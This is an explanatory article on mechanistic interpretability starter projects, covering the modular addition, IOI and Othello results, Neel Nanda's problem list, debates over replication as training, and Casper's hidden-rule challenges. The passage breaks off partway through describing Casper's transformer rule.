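# Starter projects in mechanistic interpretability: did they train researchers or repeat known results?

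## What were the starter projects, and why were beginners given them?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a neural network's weights and internal activations to work out how it produces its outputs. From 2022, many newcomers began with a starter project, a small research task. This was usually a replication, which repeated a published analysis to see whether the same result appeared, or an extension, which applied the analysis to a new model, task or question. Supporters say these projects taught people to do research without requiring many resources. Critics say they produced repetitive work and kept attention on easy, artificial settings.

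Much of the material for the starter projects came from three results. The first is about a tiny network that does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face. The second is about how GPT-2 Small, a language model with roughly 100 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, identifies which of two named people is receiving something. The third is about a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello.

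Neel Nanda, who worked on interpretability at the AI company Anthropic before going independent and then joining DeepMind, wrote the main list of starter problems and built the software library he recommends in it. He also led the modular addition study, co-wrote a follow-up on Othello, and mentored many of the people who took up the problems. Much of the case for starter projects is therefore his account of his own programme. In the list, he told readers that he had been involved in much of the research he was linking to, and that they should look for other researchers' opinions too.

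### Circuits, patching and sparse autoencoders

A neural network's weights are the numbers it learns during training, which then stay fixed. Its activations are the intermediate values it computes for a particular input. In a February 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Nanda compared the field's work to recovering source code from a compiled program. The program works well, but no human wrote it, and the researcher wants to find the algorithm it uses.

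All three networks are transformers, the design behind modern language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in GPT-2 and numbers or board squares in the other two. It keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information between token positions, while the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms information within a position. At the end, the network turns the last token's final vector into a score, or logit, for every candidate next token.

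A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections claimed to carry out a particular behaviour. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) define circuits as minimal subgraphs of the model, and add that researchers typically find them with one narrowly defined prompt format. So "the circuit for task X" normally means the circuit for task X as posed in a handful of sentence templates. Whole circuits were still a fairly new object of study when the starter projects began. According to Bau Lab's teaching page *Circuit Discovery*, work before 2022 mostly examined single features or neurons, and a few papers then began to trace everything responsible for a task from end to end.

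The standard tool for finding a circuit is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from another input to measure how far it causes the output. The researcher prepares two prompts that differ in one respect, a "clean" one on which the model gives the answer of interest and a "corrupted" one on which it does not. She runs the model on the corrupted prompt, swaps in one activation saved from the clean run, and records how much of the clean behaviour comes back:

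$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

To take invented numbers, suppose the measure is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", and it is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. If patching a single attention head brings it to 1.5, the score is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75, so that head's activation restores three quarters of the difference. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it restored the behaviour completely. Scores for different heads need not add up to 1, because two heads may have the same function, or one head's output may affect the other. Researchers also run the test in reverse, putting corrupted activations into a clean run to see what stops working.

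Patching a head shows that the head matters. It leaves open what the activation represents, and there single neurons are often a poor guide, since one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to get around this. It is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Given an activation vector $x$, it computes a much longer list of non-negative numbers $f_i$, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the vector as $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$, where each $d_i$ is a dictionary entry and $b$ is a constant offset. In the basic version, training minimises

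$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The left-hand term rewards accurate reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises the use of many entries, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Researchers hope that each entry then stands for something a person can name, such as French text or the second mention of a name, but the training objective does not guarantee this. None of the three original analyses used a sparse autoencoder. The method became popular after the first wave of starter projects.

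### Modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. There are only 12,769 possible pairs, and the team trained the model on 30% of them and kept the rest for testing.

A puzzle about learning drew Nanda and his co-authors to the task. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, as if it had memorised a table. Then, after around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. To explain it, the team first had to find out what the finished network was computing.

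They found that it adds by rotation. The embedding, the table of vectors with which the network represents its inputs, places each number at an angle on a circle, and it does this on several circles at once, each with its own frequency $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. In the main model five frequencies did the work: $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. So for each input $a$ the network holds $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and likewise for $b$. Write $\alpha$ for the angle $w_k a$ and $\beta$ for the angle $w_k b$, so that $\alpha + \beta$ is the angle of the sum $a+b$. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs with the identities every trigonometry student learns:

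$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

Finally, for each candidate answer $c$, the output weights compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ at each frequency and add the results. A cosine is largest when its angle is a whole number of turns. This happens at every frequency only when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113, so that candidate gets the highest logit.

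For example, 50 + 80 = 130, and 130 − 113 = 17. On the circle for $k$ = 14, adding one moves the hand 14/113 of a turn. Adding 50 moves it 700/113 turns, which is six full turns and 22/113 of a turn. Adding 80 moves it 1120/113 turns, which is nine full turns and 103/113 of a turn. The leftover fractions add up to 125/113, or one full turn and 12/113. The candidate 17 is at the same position because 14 × 17 = 238 = 2 × 113 + 12, so the gap is zero and the cosine is 1.

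One circle would not reliably pick out the correct answer. The wrong answer 25 sits at 11/113 on this circle, right beside the correct position, and has a cosine of 0.998. At $k$ = 35, though, 25 falls almost opposite the correct position and has a cosine of −0.99. If we weight the five frequencies equally (the real network's weights differ somewhat), the correct answer, 17, scores 5 in total and 25 scores about 1.4. This is why the network needs several frequencies. A beginner can do this calculation on paper and then look for it in the weights.

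The evidence for the mechanism is unusually strong. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP, 433 had more than 85% of their variation explained by a formula in a single frequency. When the researchers deleted every frequency except the five from the network's output, the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) fell by 70%, so what they deleted had been noise. When they removed from the MLP's output the ten directions that carry the five sines and five cosines, the network did worse than uniform guessing. The mechanism also helped with the original puzzle. By tracking the five frequencies through training, the researchers saw the rotation method form gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, well before test accuracy jumped as the network shed its memorised answers.

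The result quickly became a textbook case, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses it as a worked example of an algorithm that a network has learned. But beginners who altered the setup could not count on finding the same mechanism. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites later work in which different training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms. Nanda and colleagues also said the analysis required a great deal of manual effort for one small network and one task.

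### Indirect object identification

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues at UC Berkeley and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research studied GPT-2 Small as OpenAI had trained it. They asked how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a ball to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so they named the task indirect object identification, or IOI. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 Small preferred the right name to the other one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

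A person could write the algorithm in three lines:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Wang and colleagues claim that attention heads in GPT-2 Small implement roughly this procedure. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend back to the first "John" and add a signal to the residual stream indicating that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction Heads, already known for continuing repeated sequences, supply a similar signal by a different route, with the help of Previous Token Heads. S-Inhibition Heads (the S stands for subject) carry the signal to the end of the prompt, where it steers the Name Mover Heads away from "John". The Name Mover Heads therefore attend mainly to "Mary", and they copy whatever name they attend to into the output. To check the copying, Wang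 and colleagues simulated each Name Mover Head attending perfectly to a name. That name was among the top five predicted tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

The team found this by working backwards from the output. They used path patching, a refinement of activation patching that replaces a head's contribution only along chosen routes through the network. The replacement values came from prompts with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that nobody in the sentence was the obvious recipient. If replacing a head's contribution caused a large drop in the logit difference, they counted that head as part of the circuit. They then looked for earlier heads that influenced those heads, and repeated the process back towards the input.

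Some findings did not fit the three-line version. Two Negative Name Mover Heads make the correct answer less likely. Knocking out all the Name Mover Heads at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, called Backup Name Mover Heads, took over the copying. Anyone who judged a head's importance by deleting it would have wrongly concluded that the Name Mover Heads hardly mattered.

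The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes. (The workshop abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28.) To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside it with average activations, so that only the circuit could respond to the names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit alone kept 87% of the model's performance, a figure they call faithfulness.

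The often-quoted 87% is weaker evidence than it sounds. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model on the same test, so the test does not distinguish a fuller explanation from a cruder one. As a harder check, the authors searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the whole model behave differently. Some sets produced a difference of 3.09, nearly as large as the original effect, so the circuit is missing something that GPT-2 Small uses for this task. The authors also left the MLP layers largely unexplored, although the model fails at the task when all of them after the first are knocked out. They reported these gaps, and each was an obvious next project.

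### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips any opposing discs caught between two of the mover's own. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer only on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated legal games. Each move was given as the name of a square, and the model was never shown the board or told the rules. Given the start of a new game, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games could not explain this, because the error rate on test games was still only 0.02% when the model was trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

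Li and colleagues tested whether the network kept track of the board internally by training probes, small classifiers that take a network's activations as input and predict some property, in this case whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, was wrong at least 20% of the time in every layer. A probe with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%. From this difference, they concluded that the network represents the board in a nonlinear form. To check that the probe's success wasn't incidental, they edited the activations until the probe predicted a board with one disc flipped. The network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered position.

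The "nonlinear" part was soon overturned. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained network but classified each square by whether it held a disc belonging to the player about to move, a disc belonging to the opponent, or nothing. Linear probes for black and white had reached only about 75% accuracy. With the "mine" and "theirs" labels, a linear probe reached 99.6%.

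The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it. If the network stores ownership, a black disc counts as "mine" on one turn and "theirs" on the next. Recovering the disc's colour then means combining ownership with whose turn it is, which no single weighted sum can do. The network did have a simple code, but the earlier probe was trained on labels for colour instead of ownership.

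The new labels also made the network easy to edit. Nanda and colleagues altered the internal board by adding one vector at each layer, whereas Li and colleagues had needed repeated gradient steps. Without an edit, the network's predictions for the altered board contained 2.72 errors on average. The older method cut this to 0.12, and adding vectors cut it to 0.10. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) made the same switch of labels and reported linear-probe accuracies from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the later ones. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) has since tested the underlying claim again.

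Late in the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board could be read correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has a method for crowded boards that takes less computation, but they did not identify the method.

### The list of 200 problems

Nanda turned material like this into a curriculum. He wrote "200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", a series of posts from 2022–23, mainly for newcomers who wanted to know where to start. Its nine categories include toy language models, image classifiers and reinforcement learning. Each post explains why its area matters, gives practical tips and resources, and lists problems by difficulty. Nanda also estimated how long problems would take, though he called these estimates very rough.

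| Rating | Nanda's description | Sample problems |
|---|---|---|
| A | Good for a beginner; a few days to two weeks after some background study | Interpret a network that finds the larger of two integers, or one that does modular subtraction |
| B | Approachable, but at least several weeks | Five-digit addition; how GPT-2 Small completes three-letter acronyms |
| C | Harder or fuzzier; could fill an internship of two to three months | Reverse-engineer the Othello network |
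| D | Ambitious, with only a rough idea to go on | How large models learn from a few examples in the prompt (rated C to D) |

*Interpreting Algorithmic Problems*, a community page that tracks one category of the list, includes typical examples of the easier problems, such as sorting lists of fixed length, permuting a list, and continuing a Fibonacci-style sequence.

The three famous results come up often in the relevant posts. A reader could repeat the modular addition analysis with a different activation function, check whether the IOI circuit reappears in five copies of GPT-2 Small trained from different random starting points, or train a miniature network on a simplified IOI task and compare its solution with the one in GPT-2. But by a rough count, only about twenty entries in the posts on real language models and on algorithmic tasks build directly on the three results, and the list as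 a whole ranged much more widely. If newcomers crowded onto the same few problems, it was partly because of their own choices and partly because it was comfortable to have a finished example to copy.

Nanda made modest claims for the algorithmic problems, in which a small network learns an artificial task with a known rule. He described them as interpretability on an easy setting, because the networks are tiny, each does one job, and the researcher knows the true rule. That made them cleaner than real language models and, he wrote, probably less useful to study, but a great way to practise. He was generally less excited about them than about other categories, and he guessed that nothing specific to the sines and cosines of modular addition would carry over to other problems, though the way of thinking might. He told AXRP he was unsure how far findings from small models would hold in very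 large ones. His best evidence that they could was induction heads, which he and colleagues had found first in two-layer models and then in every transformer they checked, up to about 13 billion parameters.

He had a second aim, and it sits uneasily beside the first. He wanted the list to produce knowledge as well as researchers. The field had perhaps three published examples of well-understood circuits in language models, he wrote, and he wanted at least twenty. By the training standard, a replication that finds exactly what the original found can be a success, and Nanda told readers that a project which flopped scientifically was still a win if they came away with skills. As a contribution to the stock of understood circuits, the same project adds very little. Supporters and critics of starter projects are often applying different standards to the same piece of work. (Nanda himself marked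 the list as out of date in July 2024.)

### Why beginners got these problems

The first reason was cost, which mattered a great deal to a student with a laptop and no laboratory. Nanda's rule of thumb was that a free notebook on Colab, Google's browser-based coding service, could run models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of GPT-2 Small. He advised against large models as a first project because they are slower and messier and need expensive hardware. Li and colleagues had published their trained Othello network, so nobody needed to train another.

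Small models also give quick feedback. A newcomer can guess that an attention head copies names, patch it, and soon learn whether the guess was any good. Nanda's advice for finding circuits relied on this quick feedback. He suggested exploring a few prompts quickly, forming a hypothesis, trying to break it, and only then using slower, more rigorous methods.

IOI is also convenient because the answer is a single token, there is one natural wrong answer to compare it with, and a few lines of code can generate thousands of prompts. Nanda recommended looking for other tasks with these features. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which applies sparse features to GPT-2 Small, gives three reasons for choosing IOI: success is easy to score, the templates vary in controlled ways, and the findings can be compared with an existing literature. The reasons for giving the task to a student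 are nearly the same.

Beginners also had software ready to use. Wang and colleagues released the code for all their experiments, and the modular addition paper came with an annotated notebook. Nanda's library, TransformerLens, loads GPT-2-style models and lets the user read or replace any activation. The same code runs on a different model once the user changes the model name. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, a recorded discussion with three of the paper's authors, Nanda pointed viewers to the library, the notebooks and a set of next tasks, such as acronyms and turning names into email addresses. A beginner could watch the video and then patch a head without writing much code.

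The checkable answer deserves more suspicion than the other advantages. In modular addition and Othello, the correct output is certain because anyone can compute a remainder or write a program that tracks a board. But a beginner knows the correct mechanism from published work. One paper showed that the network adds by rotation, and Wang and colleagues labelled the heads that move names. The published answer lets a learner working alone find out whether her code has a bug, but she may also find the mechanism because she was told what to look for. By 2026 the IOI answer was so widely known that GPT-5, asked about the circuit in an experiment in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), gave its main parts and listed individual heads, though it wrongly credited the original paper to Anthropic.

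People close to the projects saw early on that work might be repeated. Jay Bailey, a reader of the list, compiled a *spreadsheet for 200 concrete problems in interpretability* so that others could scan the problems and sort them by difficulty. Its secondary purpose was to help people find collaborators and avoid repeating earlier work.

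## Which research skills does replicating a known circuit practise?

A learner who repeats the IOI analysis gets plenty of practice at some research skills and almost none at others. Nanda's way of sorting research skills helps tell them apart. He groups them by how soon a person finds out whether she did well, because people learn fastest from quick feedback.

| Wait for feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
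| Minutes to hours | Planning and writing the code for an experiment; running and debugging it; reading a single result |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; deciding whether to continue or change direction; rejecting a bad idea without first spending a project on it |
| Months | Having good research ideas |

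Nanda advises learning the skills roughly in that order. He suggests that newcomers spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, they should work in sprints of one or two weeks and change projects after each sprint unless the current one is going very well. The rows overlap somewhat. Most bugs show up within minutes, but some, such as prompts split into the wrong tokens, can spoil results for much longer before anyone notices. Nanda counts spotting such bugs among the slower skills.

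Nanda bases the scheme on experience and offers no measurements for it. He had supervised more than 20 papers by the time he wrote *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025). In *leogao's shortform*, a series of notes on machine learning research, leogao also gives great weight to fast feedback, but remarks that implementing something already known to work is always vastly easier than researching something new. That is a good reason for a beginner to start with a replication, but it also makes her success weak evidence that she can do original research.

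### Research taste, and how beginners do without it

Research taste is the judgement that lets a researcher pick promising questions and drop bad ones early. In Nanda's view, researchers also use taste to decide which odd results deserve a closer look, design experiments that separate two explanations, and work out which of their findings make the most interesting claim they can defend.

Research taste is slow to learn because there are few chances to practise it. A beginner can practise reading plots thirty times a day by running quick experiments, but if each of her ideas takes three months to test, she gets only four chances a year to learn what a good idea looks like.

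Nanda tells beginners to ignore research taste at first and to "cheat" by taking a question from a mentor or making a small extension to a published paper. A learner can also say what she thinks her mentor would do and why, and get a correction in the same meeting instead of months later.

Beginners also need the fast skills before they can learn from the slow feedback. If a beginner tests her own idea and finds nothing, but cannot yet trust her code, she cannot tell whether the idea was bad or the test was broken, so the failure teaches her very little about ideas.

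Replicating a known circuit doesn't give a novice the experience of pursuing a bad idea, because somebody else has already shown that the idea was worth pursuing. Nanda warns that taste often looks like conviction, and that novices tend to become confident in their ideas before they can recognise the bad ones. He thinks it does people good to pursue an idea they are sure about once or twice and find out they were wrong. In his schedule, he makes room for this by keeping the throwaway stage to a few weeks. A person who replicates circuits for a year follows his advice to start with throwaway projects but not his advice to move on.

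### Five days with the IOI circuit

A beginner who knows the basics might set aside five days to replicate the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small and test it on one new type of prompt.

A student replicating Wang and colleagues' circuit starts by loading the model, writing code that fills sentence templates with names, and measuring the difference between the two names' logits. If her code is right, the average difference is near 3.56 and the correct name has the higher logit about 99% of the time. This practises the fast skills of writing, running and debugging code. She hasn't had to find a behaviour worth studying or work out that logit difference would be a good way to measure it, because Wang and colleagues had already done both.

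A beginner replicating a known circuit patches each of the model's 144 attention heads in turn and plots the scores as a grid, with one row per layer. She then picks out the heads with unusual scores and checks which words they attend to, which is good practice at interpreting a single result. Two of these heads have scores with the wrong sign because they push against the correct answer. Without the paper, she would have to use her own research taste to decide whether this was a bug, a curiosity or a discovery. Instead of making that judgement, she can look up the heads in the paper, which identifies them as Negative Name Mover Heads.

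On Wednesday she traces the circuit backwards with path patching, from the Name Mover Heads to the S-Inhibition Heads and then to the heads that detect the repeated name. She has to keep track of what each patch can show, which builds the conceptual understanding that Nanda expects to take days. She can follow the order of the published experiments, whereas in new research she would also have to choose which of many possible routes to test next.

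On Thursday she replaces everything outside the 26 heads with average activations and finds that most of the logit difference survives. Then she deletes the Name Mover Heads, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference barely changes because the backup heads take over. This may be the most valuable hour of the week, since she sees a sensible test produce a misleading result in her own notebook. But she already knew about the backup heads, so she has yet to catch an interpretability illusion herself.

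On Friday she tries prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the park, Mary was given a ball by". The right answer, "John", is still the only name that appears once, but it now names the giver instead of the recipient. If GPT-2 Small discards the repeated name and outputs the other one, the same heads should produce the answer.

She first has to check that the model can complete these sentences. If it can, but different heads matter, the model may be using another mechanism for this kind of sentence, or her code may be wrong. The last word of the new prompt comes one token later than in the original, so a script that patches a fixed position will patch the wrong word. She can't look up the answer in a published figure. She has to think of a control, decide what to try that day, and tolerate being confused for a while.

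She therefore spends four of the five days mostly on skills that give feedback within minutes or hours, and only Friday calls for much exploration. She gets no practice at changing direction, because the plan's result is guaranteed and she never has a reason to abandon it. If she spent two days on the replication and three on the new prompts, she would spend much more of the week exploring.

The shortage of exploration matters because, in Nanda's experience, researchers often spend more than half of a project working out what is going on and what their plan should be. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they should already have a clear hypothesis to test, when they should still be exploring. A replication provides a clear hypothesis from the start, so it gives them little practice at this. Nanda is the best-known advocate of these projects, but he does not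 regard replication as complete training. Alongside extensions of papers, he therefore recommends open-ended starter projects, such as playing with an unfamiliar model to see what it does.

### The effect of knowing the answer

leogao reckons that any long and complex enough project will almost certainly contain a bug that invalidates weeks or months of work. But if the beginner's average logit difference on Monday is 0.4, she knows at once that she has probably made a mistake. In original research, 0.4 might simply be a fact about the model, and she could build on it for a month before finding the error. Replication lets her practise a slow skill, the detection of subtle bugs, with fast feedback.

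A beginner will check some results much more carefully than others. If she gets 0.4, she will look for a bug, but if she gets 3.5, she will probably move on, even though two errors may have cancelled out. Thursday's test makes such errors easy to miss because it hardly separates the full circuit from a cruder one. She can accidentally leave out several heads, still get close to the published figure, and conclude that she has succeeded.

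The published labels cause a similar problem. Once a researcher has read that an attention head moves names, she has less reason to look for text on which it does something else.

Nanda says the mark of a good researcher is a deep commitment to scepticism about her own results, and that this takes constant effort. He suggests spending five minutes before each test listing ways the hypothesis could be false. This is hard to do sincerely when the hypothesis comes from a famous paper. A learner can recover some of the benefit by hiding the paper's list of attention heads, writing her own account of the circuit, and then comparing the two. Researchers have also built networks whose mechanism the investigator does not know beforehand, and these are a much stricter test.

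### The argument over the open letter

In 2023 Roman Leventov raised a different objection to this kind of training in *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*. MATS, then called SERI MATS, is a mentored AI safety research programme where many newcomers to interpretability trained. Leventov mainly complained that it taught too little philosophy of science and research strategy. He also doubted that interpretability by hand still made much sense, and thought that only automated and black-box methods, which don't use a model's internals, were practical to develop.

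He softened this after a comment from a reader called Hoagy, adding that manual work still had some value because it could ground scientific theories of how neural networks function. But he said researchers should then choose experiments that test a particular theory's predictions. He objected to working through problems at random on the assumption that all of them will eventually need solving.

One commenter replied that people very often took their projects from Nanda's list and often did them to build skills. In traditional sciences, the commenter wrote, people often spend years practising on toy problems that "no serious researcher would work on", because this is how they learn to do better work. The commenter said that newcomers to interpretability need not spend years on this, but that it was wrong to judge their exercises as attempts at discovery.

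Leventov replied that this assumes the problems on Nanda's list are easier than problems that test a theory. He wasn't sure that anyone had looked into it, and he pointed out that the same problem could be both.

He was right about the overlap. The Friday prompts test a definite prediction, that the heads respond to repetition and not to who receives the ball, and they require no extra work from the beginner. A mentor helping a student choose an extension can nearly always look for one with this property. His argument is weaker as advice on where to begin, because a failed prediction counts against a theory only if the experiment was sound, and beginners have yet to learn how to run sound experiments. Automation wasn't ready to replace the manual work in 2023 either. Another commenter had spent a hackathon weekend getting ChatGPT to interpret individual neurons and found meaningful correlations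 for one or two in every fifty.

The commenter's comparison with other sciences explains why it is unfair to call every repetitive project a waste, but it doesn't show that the practice works. It relies on transfer, meaning that a skill learned on one kind of problem helps a person succeed on a different kind, and whether that happens here is the point in dispute. The comparison also fits private exercises better than published ones. Physics students don't normally publish their problem sets, whereas a newcomer who publishes a paper on a small circuit is asking other researchers to spend time on it.

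The director of MATS replied in the comments that mentors had the final say over which projects they offered. The programme also taught strategy outside the projects. It had run several workshops on research strategy for its winter 2022–23 cohort, and its staff met participants individually to help when they were stuck. A participant who replicated a circuit there might therefore learn to prioritise from the people around her, while a student working alone at home would not have that help.

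Later in the discussion, Leventov said he expected AI systems to produce a large share of future research, and he wanted programmes to train people to be good at finding weaknesses in other people's work. This counts in favour of replication, which involves checking another researcher's claim. But a beginner learns to find weaknesses only if the claim could be wrong, and few start on the IOI circuit thinking the claim might be wrong.

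### The evidence from Amsterdam

The best source of measured results is outside interpretability training. *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency* (Lucic, Bleeker and colleagues, 2021) describes a compulsory course in the University of Amsterdam's master's programme in AI. About 150 students take it each year, working full-time for four weeks in groups of three or four. Each group reimplements a published algorithm and repeats the paper's experiments. If the code is already public, the group must also extend the method.

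The staff choose 10 to 15 papers beforehand, and each must have a public dataset and experiments that can run on a single graphics processor. Teaching assistants meet the groups twice a week and comment on a draft report halfway through. The students have already taken four courses in machine learning and related subjects, which Lucic and colleagues consider essential.

In the 2019–20 course, 79 of 149 students filled in the evaluation form, and 67.8% of them were satisfied or very satisfied overall. Satisfaction was 81.3% for feedback and 30.6% for the lectures. The authors think the replication project accounts for most of the high scores, which is plausible, but the students were rating the project and close supervision together. The next year, 23 of 144 students replied, too few for a reliable estimate.

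In the second year, outside reviewers judged the students' work when the course entered the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, an annual competition for reports that re-examine papers from major conferences. A 5% bonus on their grade encouraged students to submit, and 30 of the 32 groups did. Reviewers accepted nine of these reports, 39% of the 23 accepted across the whole challenge that year. The following year, the course's students wrote 21 of the 43 accepted papers, according to *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022).

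These are impressive results for first-year master's students with a month to do the work. The share of accepted reports is less informative than it seems, because it depends partly on how many groups one university entered. The 30% acceptance rate is a better guide to quality, and it means that reviewers rejected most groups' reports. Some of the rejected reports reproduced only a fraction of the original paper, some offered no new insight, and some had flawed experiments. One group ran the experiments but stopped before interpreting the results, and a reviewer wanted the students to look deeper into why those results were so far from the published ones.

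Reviewers were happiest with groups that went beyond repetition, for example by trying a new dataset or removing parts of a method to see which mattered. Lucic and colleagues believe their students did well in the challenge because they were required to extend the work they replicated. That fits the IOI example, where the beginner does most of her independent thinking on the day she stops following the paper.

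Several of the Amsterdam groups found evidence against the papers they were studying, and students wrote in their feedback that they had become more critical readers. One said they used to accept papers easily and would not do so again. The students could learn this because nobody had told them whether the results would hold up. A beginner who replicates the IOI circuit, by contrast, knows that hundreds of people have already done so, and if her numbers disagree with the paper she will rightly blame herself. She would do better to replicate a recent result that nobody has checked if she wants to learn the scepticism the Amsterdam students describe.

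Lucic and colleagues did not set out to measure how much the students learned. They had no comparison group that spent the month on original projects or ordinary coursework, and they did not test research skills before and after the course. They mention one group that turned its project into a workshop paper, but they did not follow the students to see who went on to do good research. Three or four students and the assistant who advised them produced each accepted report together, so a report is weak evidence of what any one student could do alone. To find out whether replication teaches research better than the alternatives, someone would have to randomly assign similar students to replications or small original projects, then give both groups the same unfamiliar problem.

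## Could people trained this way explain networks whose answer was hidden?

Unfamiliar problems for such a test exist. In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, made up two labelling rules, trained a small network on each, and published the networks without the rules. He asked solvers to write each rule as a short program and explain how the network computes its labels. They could use any tool, but anyone who guessed the rule from the outputs still had to explain the mechanism.

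In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper says he wanted solvers to work on problems they had not chosen, because he thought researchers too often picked tasks that suited their methods. Because solvers also had no published answer to look up, his challenges are the closest thing to a direct test of transfer.

Nanda was involved in this too, putting up the $1,500 in prize money with Casper. The winners asked them to give it to charity. Casper also trained one of the networks using code from the modular addition study.

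### The digit classifier

One network was a small image classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Casper used a rule to label about half the images 1 and the rest 0, and the network labeled 95.58% of the test images correctly. He hinted that the rule would fit in one sentence and that one image from the collection, a handwritten "1", might be helpful.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved it at a hackathon. They began near the output, in a layer of 200 neurons. Because the network chooses between two labels, only the difference between the two logits matters, and Wang and colleagues used the same measure for the IOI task. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn then used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the 200 activations vary most, and plotted every image along them. The images formed a V, with those the network labelled 0 at the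 corner and those it labelled 1 further out along either arm.

To find out what the arms represented, they generated the picture that most strongly activates each neuron. Many of these pictures looked like a "1", and many others like a "1" in negative. When they plotted Casper's clue image, it landed at the far end of one arm. The image furthest along the other arm was a "0", which didn't help them explain that arm. But when they swapped black and white in the clue image, the result landed on that arm.

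This suggested a rule that scores each image by multiplying every pixel $x_i$ by $c_i - 1/2$, where $c_i$ is the matching clue pixel, and adding up the results. Images with a high or low score get the label 1, and images in the middle get 0. The rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images.

Casper's actual rule used distance. He added up the differences in brightness between an image and the clue image, then assigned 1 if the total was small or large and 0 if it was medium. This is almost the same rule. If every clue pixel is either 0 or 1, then

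$$\sum_i |x_i - c_i| = \sum_i c_i - 2\sum_i x_i\left(c_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

so the distance falls by exactly two whenever the score rises by one, and a middle band of scores is also a middle band of distances. Most MNIST pixels are close to pure black or pure white, so the equation nearly holds for the real clue image.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn still had to show that the network worked this way. They sorted the 200 neurons into 48 that detect the "1", 31 that detect its negative, and 121 that do nothing. They first tried to remove the detectors by setting their activations to zero, but the results were misleading. Even when the negative-"1" detectors detect nothing, they push the network towards label 0, so zeroing them sent nearly every image to label 1. Backup heads in GPT-2 Small can make removal tests misleading in a similar way.

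They replaced each activation with its lowest value across the data instead. On images resembling the negative "1", removing the negative-"1" detectors reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while removing the "1" detectors made almost no difference. On images resembling the "1", the effects were reversed. Their last test was causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap should not matter. With all these swaps made at once, 93 to 94% of the network's labels stayed the same.

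Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability, and his verdict carries more weight because he is a critic. He regretted the clue image because it let one person find the labelling rule by playing with the model, without any interpretability. He is confident the winners would have managed without it. They might have, but they used it to identify one arm of the plot, got the idea for the other from it, and made it the template in their final formula. The tests on the detectors are therefore better evidence of the winners' skill than the rule they found.

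### The transformer

Casper's other network was nearly a copy of a starter project. Like the modular addition model, it was a one-layer transformer that took two numbers from 0 to 112. He trained it on half of the possible pairs, and it labelled about 97% of the others correctly. The difference was the rule, which he had designed to be awkward. For a pair $(x, y)$, it keeps a running total that starts at zero:

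1. Add 3 if $x^2 < 200\sqrt{y}$.
2. Subtract 2 if $y^2 < 600\sqrt{x}$.
3. Round $x^{1.5}$ down, take the remainder after dividing by 8, subtract 5, and add the result.
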